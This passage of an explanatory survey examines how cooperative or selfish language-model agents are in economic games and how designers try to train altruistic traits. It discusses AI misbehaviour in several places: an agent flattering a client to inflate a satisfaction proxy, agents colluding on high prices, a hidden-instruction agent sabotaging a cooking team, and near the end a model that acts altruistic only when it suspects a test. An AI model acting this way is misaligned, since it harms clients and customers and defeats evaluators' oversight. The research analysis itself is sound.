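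| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B declined in all four games, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-120B in three, Llama-4-Scout in two, and Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in one each. Every model declined in at least one game, so a good result in the prisoner's dilemma does not reliably predict results in the others.

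Liu and colleagues argue that a long record of past defections leads models to think less about the future. They counted words in the models' written reasoning and found that, as the history grew, mentions of betrayal and risk stayed about as frequent, while mentions of trust and mutual benefit declined. In the combinations where cooperation survived, the reasoning contained more forward-looking language.

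They also changed the history itself, because word counts cannot show what caused the decline. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered, not just its length. When they paired an agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw two, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout.

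They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it was not trained on. This fits their explanation, but 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. If so, a selfish partner could exploit it.

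Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned before deciding and 100% of the time when it did not. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated very little either way, so removing the reasoning does not help every model.

The experiments used fairly small models, and stronger ones may cope better with a long history. Still, the results suggest that a designer should limit or summarise what agents remember about each other. Tit for tat needs only the last round, so agents with a short memory can still retaliate, and they forgive more easily. CoopEval varied the visible history only between two and four rounds, which is too narrow a range to reveal the problem with long histories.

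### What a designer gains

Rules that make cooperation in an agent's own interest can work even when nobody has verified the agent's motives, including when it belongs to another company. They also still work when owners keep replacing their agents with more profitable ones. But they restrain an agent only as long as it can be punished and still needs the other agents.

The repeated-game condition shows how dependence matters. Suppose that after its partner stops cooperating, an agent can earn r a round by working alone, instead of 1. The condition becomes

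δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − r)

The required probability that the game continues rises from 0.5 at r = 1 to 0.67 at r = 2 and 0.8 at r = 2.5. At r = 3 it reaches 1, so the agent has no reason to keep cooperating, however likely the game is to continue. An AI system that could replace its human or artificial partners would be in this position.

A large enough gain from defecting has a similar effect. If a single defection brings 101 points instead of 5, the threshold is 98/100, or 0.98. To prevent that defection, a contract would need to impose a payment of at least 98 points, and somebody would have to be strong enough to collect it afterwards. If the defection gives an agent lasting control, there may be nobody left who can collect the payment.

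A designer could combine these rules with a small altruism weight. With w = 0.2, mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 to an agent and mutual defection 1.2, so the chance of continuing needed to sustain cooperation falls from 0.5 to 1.4/3.8, or about 0.37. More altruism does not always help, because above w = 1/4 an agent would rather cooperate with a defector than punish it, which gives its partner less reason to fear permanent defection.

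## How selfish or cooperative today's language-model agents are

A designer who wants to add a small altruism weight to a group of agents first needs to know how selfish the agents already are. Researchers estimate this by having language models play economic games and counting how often the models cooperate.

### Large differences between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history so far, and labelled the moves with neutral letters. Each model played against other models and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat.

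The models behaved similarly in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions. Anthropic's four larger models were between 69% and 71.5%, while its two small Haiku models were near 40%. Cooperation rates moved in opposite directions across successive models from OpenAI and Google.

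| Model line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5, 28.5% | Gemini 3, 56.8% |

GPT-5 Mini defected about twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, 94% of the time compared with 50%. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline in cooperation doesn't extend to every recent OpenAI model.

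Cooperation in the last round is better evidence of an agent's motives than its average rate, because a selfish agent gains nothing by cooperating when no round follows. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and still did so 57% of the time in round 10, compared with 10–20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% until round 9, and then dropped to zero. A purely selfish agent that cooperated only while its partner could retaliate would produce the same pattern, even though Gemini's overall rate of about 56% looks moderately altruistic. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that Claude may just not apply the end-of-game argument to its own choice.

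### Reasoning and free-riding

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether models become more selfish when they reason before answering. They compared models from four companies with reasoning counterparts, running 100 trials of each game. In their public goods game, four players each gave all or none of their 100 points, and the pot was doubled. The prompts did not give the models a goal.

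| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods, cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The Claude row compares one model with reasoning switched off and on, and shows only a small change. The other rows compare two models that also differ in training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. But when Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. In one trial, its steps included a reminder to "ensure self-interest", which the prompt had not asked for. The extra steps may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as making it calculate more.

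When GPT-4o and o1 played together for ten rounds, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on them. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 somewhat more. But groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of o1.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute to that group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. In one of the groups, members could also spend tokens to reward or fine each other. The table counts a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

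| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The paper's title fits the two o1 models. At low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly gave about half its tokens whatever happened, so it wasn't free-riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which they ran once. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of OpenAI's training.

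A broader comparison does not support a general rule that reasoning makes models less cooperative. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on six games and scored them on a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is the selfish equilibrium. Reasoning versions scored 0.02 higher on average, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.11, and instructions to think step by step had no effect. Reasoning can help a model work out that defecting would give it a higher payoff, but whether it then defects seems to depend on how its developer trained it and what goal it infers from the prompt.

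### Fair shares that ignore the stakes

A model can also cooperate when cooperation benefits nobody. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma with five models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total contributed is less than 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

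If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. If each player contributes 20, the group reaches its target and each keeps the remaining 20. The group is therefore better off contributing when p is above 0.5 and keeping everything when p is below 0.5. At p = 0, contributing lowers the giver's payoff and helps no one, so even an agent with w = 1 would give nothing.

In groups of identical agents, four of the five models gave roughly 20 units at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually gave much more. Four of the five also gave units at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues then replaced the prompt's moral wording with neutral wording, which changed little. They also told each agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered.

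| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

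Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to weighing the risk. A strong dislike of gambling could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed when the risk was 10%, but not why they contributed when it was zero and the goal had not yet been stated. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff, but they kept contributing the same amount, so ignorance doesn't explain their behavior either.

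These fixed habits can make mixed groups miss the target. Gemini gave exactly its fair share, which left nothing to cover another agent's shortfall, while Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when Qwen replaced one of the six. The agent that gives least also earns most within its group, so when Huynh and colleagues simulated six agents that copied higher earners, Qwen spread and the group did worse. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini spread instead when the risk was moderate or high.

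*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, found similar rigidity in one model family, Qwen 2.5, testing six sizes and 360 combinations of settings. Four agents with 20 tokens each played ten rounds of a public goods game in which each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. People in this game start by giving about half their tokens and give 0.91 fewer each round, whereas the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but it did not generally defect in the last round, even when the prompt announced that round.

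Teo attributes this to models recalling a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game and not updating it during play. The idea of depth comes from a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100. A player who doesn't reason about the others guesses around 50, a player who expects the others to guess 50 guesses 33, and a player who expects them to guess 33 guesses 22. Larger models tended to guess lower, though the guess rose again to 44 for the largest. The theory fits the public goods game less well. Each token contributed returns only 0.4 to its giver, so a selfish player who reasons even one step gives nothing, and deeper reasoning doesn't change that. The contributions must have another source, perhaps a tendency to share learned in training, since models fine-tuned to follow instructions contributed more at the start than untuned ones.

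### Agents that set an example

If agents give because others give, a few reliable givers might raise everyone's contributions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in 108 sessions of a public goods game. Ten agents played ten rounds with a tripled pot and kept their wealth between rounds. Zero, one or two of the ten were "anchors", simple programs that always gave everything.

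Without anchors, contributions typically started at around 55% of wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. With one anchor they barely fell, and with two they rose slightly. Showing everyone's individual contributions helped about as much as one anchor.

To test whether the agents' motives had changed, Hu and colleagues then put each agent into a single round with nine strangers and no anchors, letting it keep only a summary of its beliefs. Earlier play with anchors had no significant overall effect on how much the agents gave. DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini gave generously and GPT-4.1 gave little. GPT-4.1 gave more only after playing in a group with two anchors and public contributions.

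The anchors changed behaviour, but there is little sign that they changed motives. The test is hard to pass, though. Playing a game doesn't alter a model's weights, so only the summary could carry any lasting effect. Even an agent that sincerely wanted to match others' generosity might give less to strangers with no record.

Hu and colleagues also argue that anchors made the agents less willing to cooperate, because the agents gave less relative to what they expected from others. But an agent that predicts accurately will expect more from others when anchors are present. If its seven ordinary partners give 50% and two anchors give 100%, the average is 61%. An agent that expected 61% and still gave 50% would appear 11 points less generous than before, although it had not changed.

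### From games to teamwork

Kumar and colleagues tested whether models' behaviour in games predicts how well they work together. Using the same 41 models, they ran 17,388 simulated scientific projects, such as finding changes in animal populations. In each project, four small teams of agents worked in sequence and shared one computing budget, and a judge model scored the final report.

| More of this behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
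|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the weakest member sets the result | higher | lower | lower |
| Contributions to avert a shared loss | higher | higher | lower |
| Contributions to a public good | lower | higher | lower |
| Taking from a shared resource | lower | higher | no clear link |
| Taking from it when members can fine each other | higher | lower | higher |
| Taking from the pool in the "O-ring" game | lower | lower | lower |

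Only the O-ring result has the same direction throughout, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles robustly predict team performance. Even that result is hard to interpret as a measure of selfishness. In the O-ring game, ten players in two groups draw up to 10 units each from a pool of 200 to improve their own work, and one poor contribution can ruin a group's output. By the published formula, both groups fail if everyone draws 5 units and both succeed if everyone draws 6. Drawing units is therefore wasteful only above 6, and drawing fewer than 6 harms the team.

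The statistical evidence is also limited. The game scores differ only between models, so the analysis effectively has 41 cases, which is few for a formula that already includes six scores and five measures of size and ability. The formula has no separate term for other differences between models, which probably makes the links look more certain than they are. Kumar and colleagues claim only an association, not a cause.

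One agent that behaves differently from the rest can also change a team's result. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 three-minute episodes of a cooking game in which four GPT-5.4 mini agents make soup together. In most episodes, hidden instructions made one agent misbehave about 30% of the time while chatting cooperatively. It broke promises, took over other agents' jobs, or left ingredients in inconvenient places.

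The other agents named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes, but that was often not enough for the team to recover. Teams recovered best from broken promises, where a single message most often both named the agent and described the problem. With misplaced ingredients, only 31% of episodes included such a message. Heo and colleagues also tried a stronger prompt that told agents to identify who was causing trouble.

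| Misbehaviour | Soups, ordinary prompt | Soups, stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Broken promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Taking over jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaced ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

With the stronger prompt, agents in honest teams lost time accusing each other over ordinary delays. The prompt led to 2.1 more soups in teams with an agent that misplaced ingredients and 3 fewer in honest teams, so it raises average output only if more than 59% of teams contain such an agent. Heo and colleagues did not test the agents in economic games, but a game score for GPT-5.4 mini could not have identified the culprit, because every agent was the same model.

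### Why the results conflict

Prompt wording has some of the largest effects on cooperation. Adding one sentence about cash payoffs to the neutral version of the collective-risk prompt cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk from 18.0 to 0.3. In the CoopEval experiments, models told to maximise their own points showed almost no cooperation without supporting rules, whereas Li and Shirado left the goal open and several models cooperated nearly every time. When Huynh and colleagues removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units. The Memory Curse experiments showed that the amount of visible history can also change cooperation.

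The effect of language has been studied less. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which results depended on the language of the prompt and the persona assigned to the model, but they ran all their own games in English. Hu and colleagues searched their agents' reasoning for Chinese keywords, so language may partly explain differences between their results and those of English-language experiments.

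Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated more when players started with more points. Payoff size should make no difference to an agent that maximises U_i with no effort cost, since multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the best choice unchanged. Cooperation also varies with model generation, with opposite trends at OpenAI and Google, so findings about o1 may not hold for later reasoning models.

Models' training data also includes writing about these games. Affonso's neutral labels hide the name of the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 are the textbook ones. Gemini 3 Pro could have defected in round 10 by working out the consequences or by reproducing the standard answer. Li and Shirado did not tell models how many rounds they would play, partly to keep them from relying on training data about repeated games. Researchers can also change the payoffs until the familiar answer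 is wrong, as Huynh and colleagues did by setting the risk to zero.

### Fitting a selfishness parameter

Three of the experiments tested DeepSeek-V3 in games with known payoffs, so its choices can be compared with the altruism weight each game requires.

| Game | Weight w needed to give | What DeepSeek-V3 did |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Li and Shirado | 0.50 | Cooperated in 3% of trials |
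| Public goods, four players, Li and Shirado | 0.33 | Cooperated in 23% of trials |
| Public goods with strangers, Hu and colleagues | 0.26 | Gave about 41% of its tokens |
| Public goods, seven players, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 0.56 | Gave 72% of its tokens |

In the first three rows, the model gives more as the required weight falls, which is what a low, somewhat noisy altruism weight would produce. The fourth row doesn't fit this pattern, because the required weight is highest there and the model gives the most. That game lasted 15 rounds and let agents reward each other, so even a selfish agent might have had reasons to give. To fit one weight to all four games, a researcher would also have to estimate what the model expected from its partners.

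The formula itself may be wrong for some models. Li and Shirado also had models divide 100 points with a partner who had none. Each point given takes 1 from the model and adds 1 to the partner, so under the formula an agent with w below 1 keeps everything and one with w above 1 gives everything away. GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99% of trials. A guilt weight above 0.5 would explain this, because each point given narrows the gap by 2, but so would a rule to split equally.

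A single cooperation rate can correspond to very different weights. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, that rate would imply a w of 0.76 if its partners all cooperated in that round, and 0.32 if they all defected. A different β would change both figures.

A researcher can fit a weight to summarise how one version of a model behaved with one prompt in a narrow range of games. Nobody has shown that the weight stays the same when the prompt, the partners or the model version changes, and most of the evidence suggests that it would not. A developer who needs a weight should fit it on some of the conditions in which the agents will work, check its predictions on the others, and repeat this after every update.

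## Writing a trait into an AI's objective

A weight fitted to a model's choices describes how the model already behaves. To change that weight, a designer has to define exactly what the agent should value, train the agent to value it, and prevent later training and competition from undoing the result.

### Whose payoff, and in what units

A designer has to decide which others the altruism term in U_i covers. An agent that counts each copy of an AI model as much as each person would let one person lose 900 points to give 1,000 copies 1 point each. An agent that counts only the parties to a deal ignores everyone else the deal affects.

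The designer also needs a common scale for different agents' payoffs. Multiplying an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices, so "one unit of another's payoff" has no meaning until someone fixes the unit. Suppose a scheduling agent can raise A's satisfaction by 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, or B's by 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the raw scores favours B. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 makes the gains 0.2 and 0.1, which favours A, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to both. If people choose their own scales, each gains by exaggerating. Measuring payoffs in money provides a common unit, but it counts a given sum the same for a rich person as for a poor one.

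Most researchers who train models on games avoid these problems, because a payoff table lists both players' points in the same unit. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi point out in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025) that in practice an agent rewarded for the total payoff must observe or estimate what the other player receives. A norm such as "do not defect against a cooperator" is easier to apply, because the agent only has to remember the other player's last move.

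### When the agent improves the report

Nobody can observe welfare directly, so designers use a proxy such as a satisfaction score. Suppose an agent has ten hours to spend on a client. Its utility is the client's satisfaction score, with w = 1, minus 0.6 for each hour it works. An hour of real help raises both the client's welfare and the score by 1. An hour of flattery raises the score by 1.5 but lowers welfare by 0.2, because the client's problem gets worse in the meantime.

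| How the agent spends ten hours | Reported satisfaction | Client's welfare | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Flattering | 15 | −2 | 9 |
| Resting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent spends all ten hours on flattery. With w = 0 it would have rested and left the client's welfare at 0, so the altruism weight makes the client worse off. Making the agent lazier doesn't fix this, because at an effort cost of 1.2 an hour, helping is worth −2 to the agent and flattering is still worth 3.

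The designer could survey the client a month later instead. If an hour of flattery then adds only 0.5 to the report while an hour of help still adds 1, the agent helps. But it now has a reason to look for ways to influence the later survey. A less skilful agent, whose flattery never added more than 0.5 an hour, would have helped from the start, so a designer who tested only that agent would have missed the problem.

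Proxies for other traits have similar gaps. A penalty on tokens doesn't count the computation that a short command can start. If a guilt term penalizes an agent for having higher recorded payoffs than others, the agent can reduce the penalty by keeping some of its gains off the record.

### Teaching GPT-4o two utility functions

Describing a trait in the prompt is the simplest way to give it to a model, but it works unreliably. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context, and found that they often failed to act on it, especially when the moral choice lowered their own payoff. Instructions to be selfish can fail too. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested in a sequential prisoner's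 dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move. It still chose to cooperate almost every time in response to cooperation, although defecting would have earned it more.

They then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o. They generated sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, calculated the best strategy under a chosen utility function, and trained the model on the solutions and the reasoning behind them. One version learned from the choices of homo economicus, which maximises its own payoff, and the other from those of homo moralis with κ = 0.5. Each training set had only 400 examples.

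In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and its victim 34. The agent is equally likely to move first or second. It assumes that others cooperate as often as people in an earlier experiment expected: 33% of the time as first mover, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection. If a selfish agent moves first, it expects

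cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2
defecting: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

It therefore cooperates as first mover, in the hope of a cooperative reply. As second mover it always defects.

Homo moralis also considers what it would get if the other player used the same strategy. Two players with the selfish strategy would get 34 and 90, or 62 on average. Two players who cooperated first and returned cooperation would get 81 each. If Homo moralis weighs this imagined result and the payoff it expects given those assumptions equally, the cooperative strategy is worth (49.7 + 81)/2 = 65.3 and the selfish one (51.2 + 62)/2 = 56.6. It therefore returns cooperation.

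Lu and colleagues picked 320 of the 400 games so that altruism or inequity aversion would have led to a different strategy. This made the model less likely to learn the right moves from the wrong preference.

The training changed how GPT-4o played. The table shows how often each player cooperated in the sequential prisoner's dilemma across six sets of payoffs.

| | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
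|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function with envy, guilt and κ to the choices in this game and two others.

| | Envy | Guilt | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
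| Selfish version (target 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral version (target 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral version's κ rose most of the way to its target, but much of the original guilt remained. The selfish version's κ moved away from its target. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set may have been too small, or that κ is hard to infer from choices when an agent expects others to act as it does.

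The selfish version also cooperated every time it moved first, even though its stated beliefs about the other player implied that defecting would earn a higher payoff. Cooperation was the correct first move in many of the training examples, and the model seems to have learned this common answer better than the calculation behind it.

### New games and moral dilemmas

The two versions followed their utility functions less closely in games they had not trained on. In the trust game, a selfish player keeps the money that a partner invests, but the selfish version returned some of it 55% of the time. In the ultimatum game, one player offers an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and both get 10 if the other player refuses. The selfish version refused every offer of 15, so it got 10 points instead of 15.

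The moral version also departed from its theory. Lu and colleagues explain that homo moralis would propose an unequal split in the ultimatum game and accept any offer. The moral version instead always proposed an equal split and accepted only 49% of unequal offers, which is closer to how someone with a strong sense of fairness would behave.

Some of these results depended on identity cues, the instructions that define what kind of agent the model is. Without them, the selfish version returned money in only 9% of trust games. In one prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, the moral version cooperated as first mover in 90% of sessions with the cues and in none without them. It followed the formula more closely without the cues, because if the first mover defects and the second cooperates, the two get 90 and 10, an average of 50, which is more than the 45 from mutual cooperation.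 Lu and colleagues describe the overall effect of the cues as limited, and in most of the prisoner's dilemmas it was. Still, a designer could not assume that the trait would persist if the prompt changed.

The next questions came from earlier research on self-driving cars, the problem behind the Moral Machine experiment. When a car had to kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, untuned GPT-4o and both new versions always judged it moral to sacrifice the passenger. The three models then rated, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives.

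| | With a family member in the car | With a coworker in the car |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 37 |
| GPT-4o before training | 66 | 71 |
| Selfish version | 20 | 88 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 |

The moral version's answers were steady, which Lu and colleagues see as evidence of a Kantian rule that treats everyone alike. But untuned GPT-4o was nearly as steady, and gave the same average rating with a family member in the car. The selfish version's answers changed a great deal, in the direction one might expect. Yet with a family member on board, its willingness to buy a car that always protected its passengers was 0, which is strange for a selfish buyer.

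### The pricing test

The most practical test was a market with two sellers. Each agent pays 1 for every unit it sells and sets a price p_i in each of 300 rounds. Its sales are

q_i = 100 × exp(8 − 4p_i) / (exp(8 − 4p_1) + exp(8 − 4p_2) + 1)

If each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, which tends to encourage collusion, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

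| Pair of sellers | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untuned GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two selfish agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| One selfish, one moral | 1.66 and 1.68 | 1.48 and 1.49 |

Untuned GPT-4o, which had been very cooperative in the games, charged the most under the collusive prompt. Cooperating with a rival seller means keeping prices high, so a trait that helps the other player can hurt customers. In the mixed pair, the moral agent tended to settle on a price and stay there, which let its selfish rival sustain a high price too and earn more.

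Lu and colleagues consider the moral agents' low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but the homo moralis formula points the other way. If a seller imagines its rival charging the same price, it does best at the monopoly price of 1.93. In a single round, the equilibrium price for two homo moralis sellers satisfies

4 × (p − 1) × (1 − (1 + κ) × s) = 1

where s is each seller's share of potential customers. At κ = 0 this gives 1.47, at κ = 1 it gives 1.93, and at the trained value of κ = 0.5 it gives about 1.71. The moral agents charged less than that under both prompts. Under the competitive prompt they even charged slightly less than two selfish sellers would in equilibrium.

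The moral agents may have learned to consider customers, whom the formula leaves out, or just to associate morality with modest prices. Either would be good for buyers, but Lu and colleagues used a different preference to generate the training data. Small differences, such as 1.44 against 1.48, are also weak evidence because there were only three runs for each pair of identical agents under each prompt.

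After the fine-tuning, the model scored much higher on safety benchmarks unrelated to games. On a sample of 100 prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, its score for resistance rose from 0.22 to 0.84. It answered 96% of harmless questions containing alarming words, compared with 92% for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, and its factual accuracy hardly changed. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, attribute the gains to the Kantian fine-tuning. But neither paper gives these scores for the selfish version, so the gains could come from training on step-by-step solutions of any kind rather than from the moral content.

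### Training with moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues gave their model rewards and let it find a strategy by trial and error, without showing it any solutions. Their model was small (Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters) and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are 3, 1 and 0. The table shows what it learned against a tit-for-tat opponent.

| Reward | Behaviour after training |
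|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defected |
| Own payoff plus the other's | Cooperated |
| −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never broke this norm, and usually cooperated |
| Own payoff, with the same penalty of 3 | Cooperated and defected about equally often, but avoided breaking the norm |

A model trained for 500 episodes to be selfish became more cooperative after another 500 episodes with a moral reward. In later tests, it played much like a model that had received only the moral reward. This is encouraging for repairing selfish models, but it suggests a later selfish reward could undo moral training as easily.

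The trained models then played four other games, with new names for the moves. The model trained on the norm kept following it. The model trained on the total payoff cooperated in every game, including one where defection would have produced a higher total.

The training payoffs explain this mistake. In the original game, the total payoff is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 2 to the total whatever the other player does. A model that always cooperates gets the same reward as one that calculates which move maximises the total, so training could not favour the calculation. A designer could distinguish the two models by adding games where a player must defect to maximise the total.

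The model also learned to associate each of the two move names used in training with a particular kind of move, so its behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the names' meanings. It tended to choose the names in the trained pattern even in some unrelated prompts that contained no payoffs.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used written dilemmas rather than games, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to label which option utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics would each favour, so the labels reflect that model's judgement. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B separately for each framework on 119 dilemmas where the frameworks disagreed, and tested it on 50 others.

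The utilitarian alignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and the duty-based score from 0.21 to 0.66. Training on virtue ethics never raised that framework's score above its starting value of 0.59. These scores measure how the model's choices fit one framework relative to the other two, so 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of its choices were utilitarian. They are also the best scores on the test dilemmas at any point in training, so they overstate how well the method works. For example, the duty-based model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

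An and Du's reward was based partly on keywords, as a proxy for reasoning. The model got 3 points for choosing the option that fitted the framework, lost 1 for choosing the other option, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also got 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points. This bonus can't make up for a wrong choice, which earns at most −1 + 2 = 1 point, while a right choice earns at least 3. But the model gets the bonus even if the reasoning containing those words didn't influence its choice, so its explanations become weaker evidence of why it chose as it did.

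The effects of all three methods transferred somewhat beyond the training examples. The reward for a norm transferred best between games, perhaps because the model could follow the norm without comparing totals. None of these experiments tested more than two agents at a time, so they don't show whether the traits would work in a larger group.

### What behaviour can show about motive

Chen and colleagues propose that regulators use economic games to measure an AI system's preferences before companies deploy it. An evaluator would fit a utility function to the system's choices, then check whether the function predicted the system's behaviour in new games and simulated markets. The resulting certificate would apply to one model version with a particular prompt, set of tools and area of use. Changing any of these would require a new test.

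A company could add a layer that detects familiar games and plays them fairly. Evaluators could respond by varying the payoffs and descriptions and looking for suspiciously uniform behaviour. A model that always cooperates, as GPT-4o nearly did, would then stand out. These checks are less useful against a model that can work out what an altruistic agent would do and copies it whenever it suspects a test, because it would respond to the payoffs as an altruistic agent would.

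Even if the AI is not being deceptive, the tests have to include conditions in which different motives lead to different choices. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would at least consider wiping out malaria if a reliable genie made it easy.

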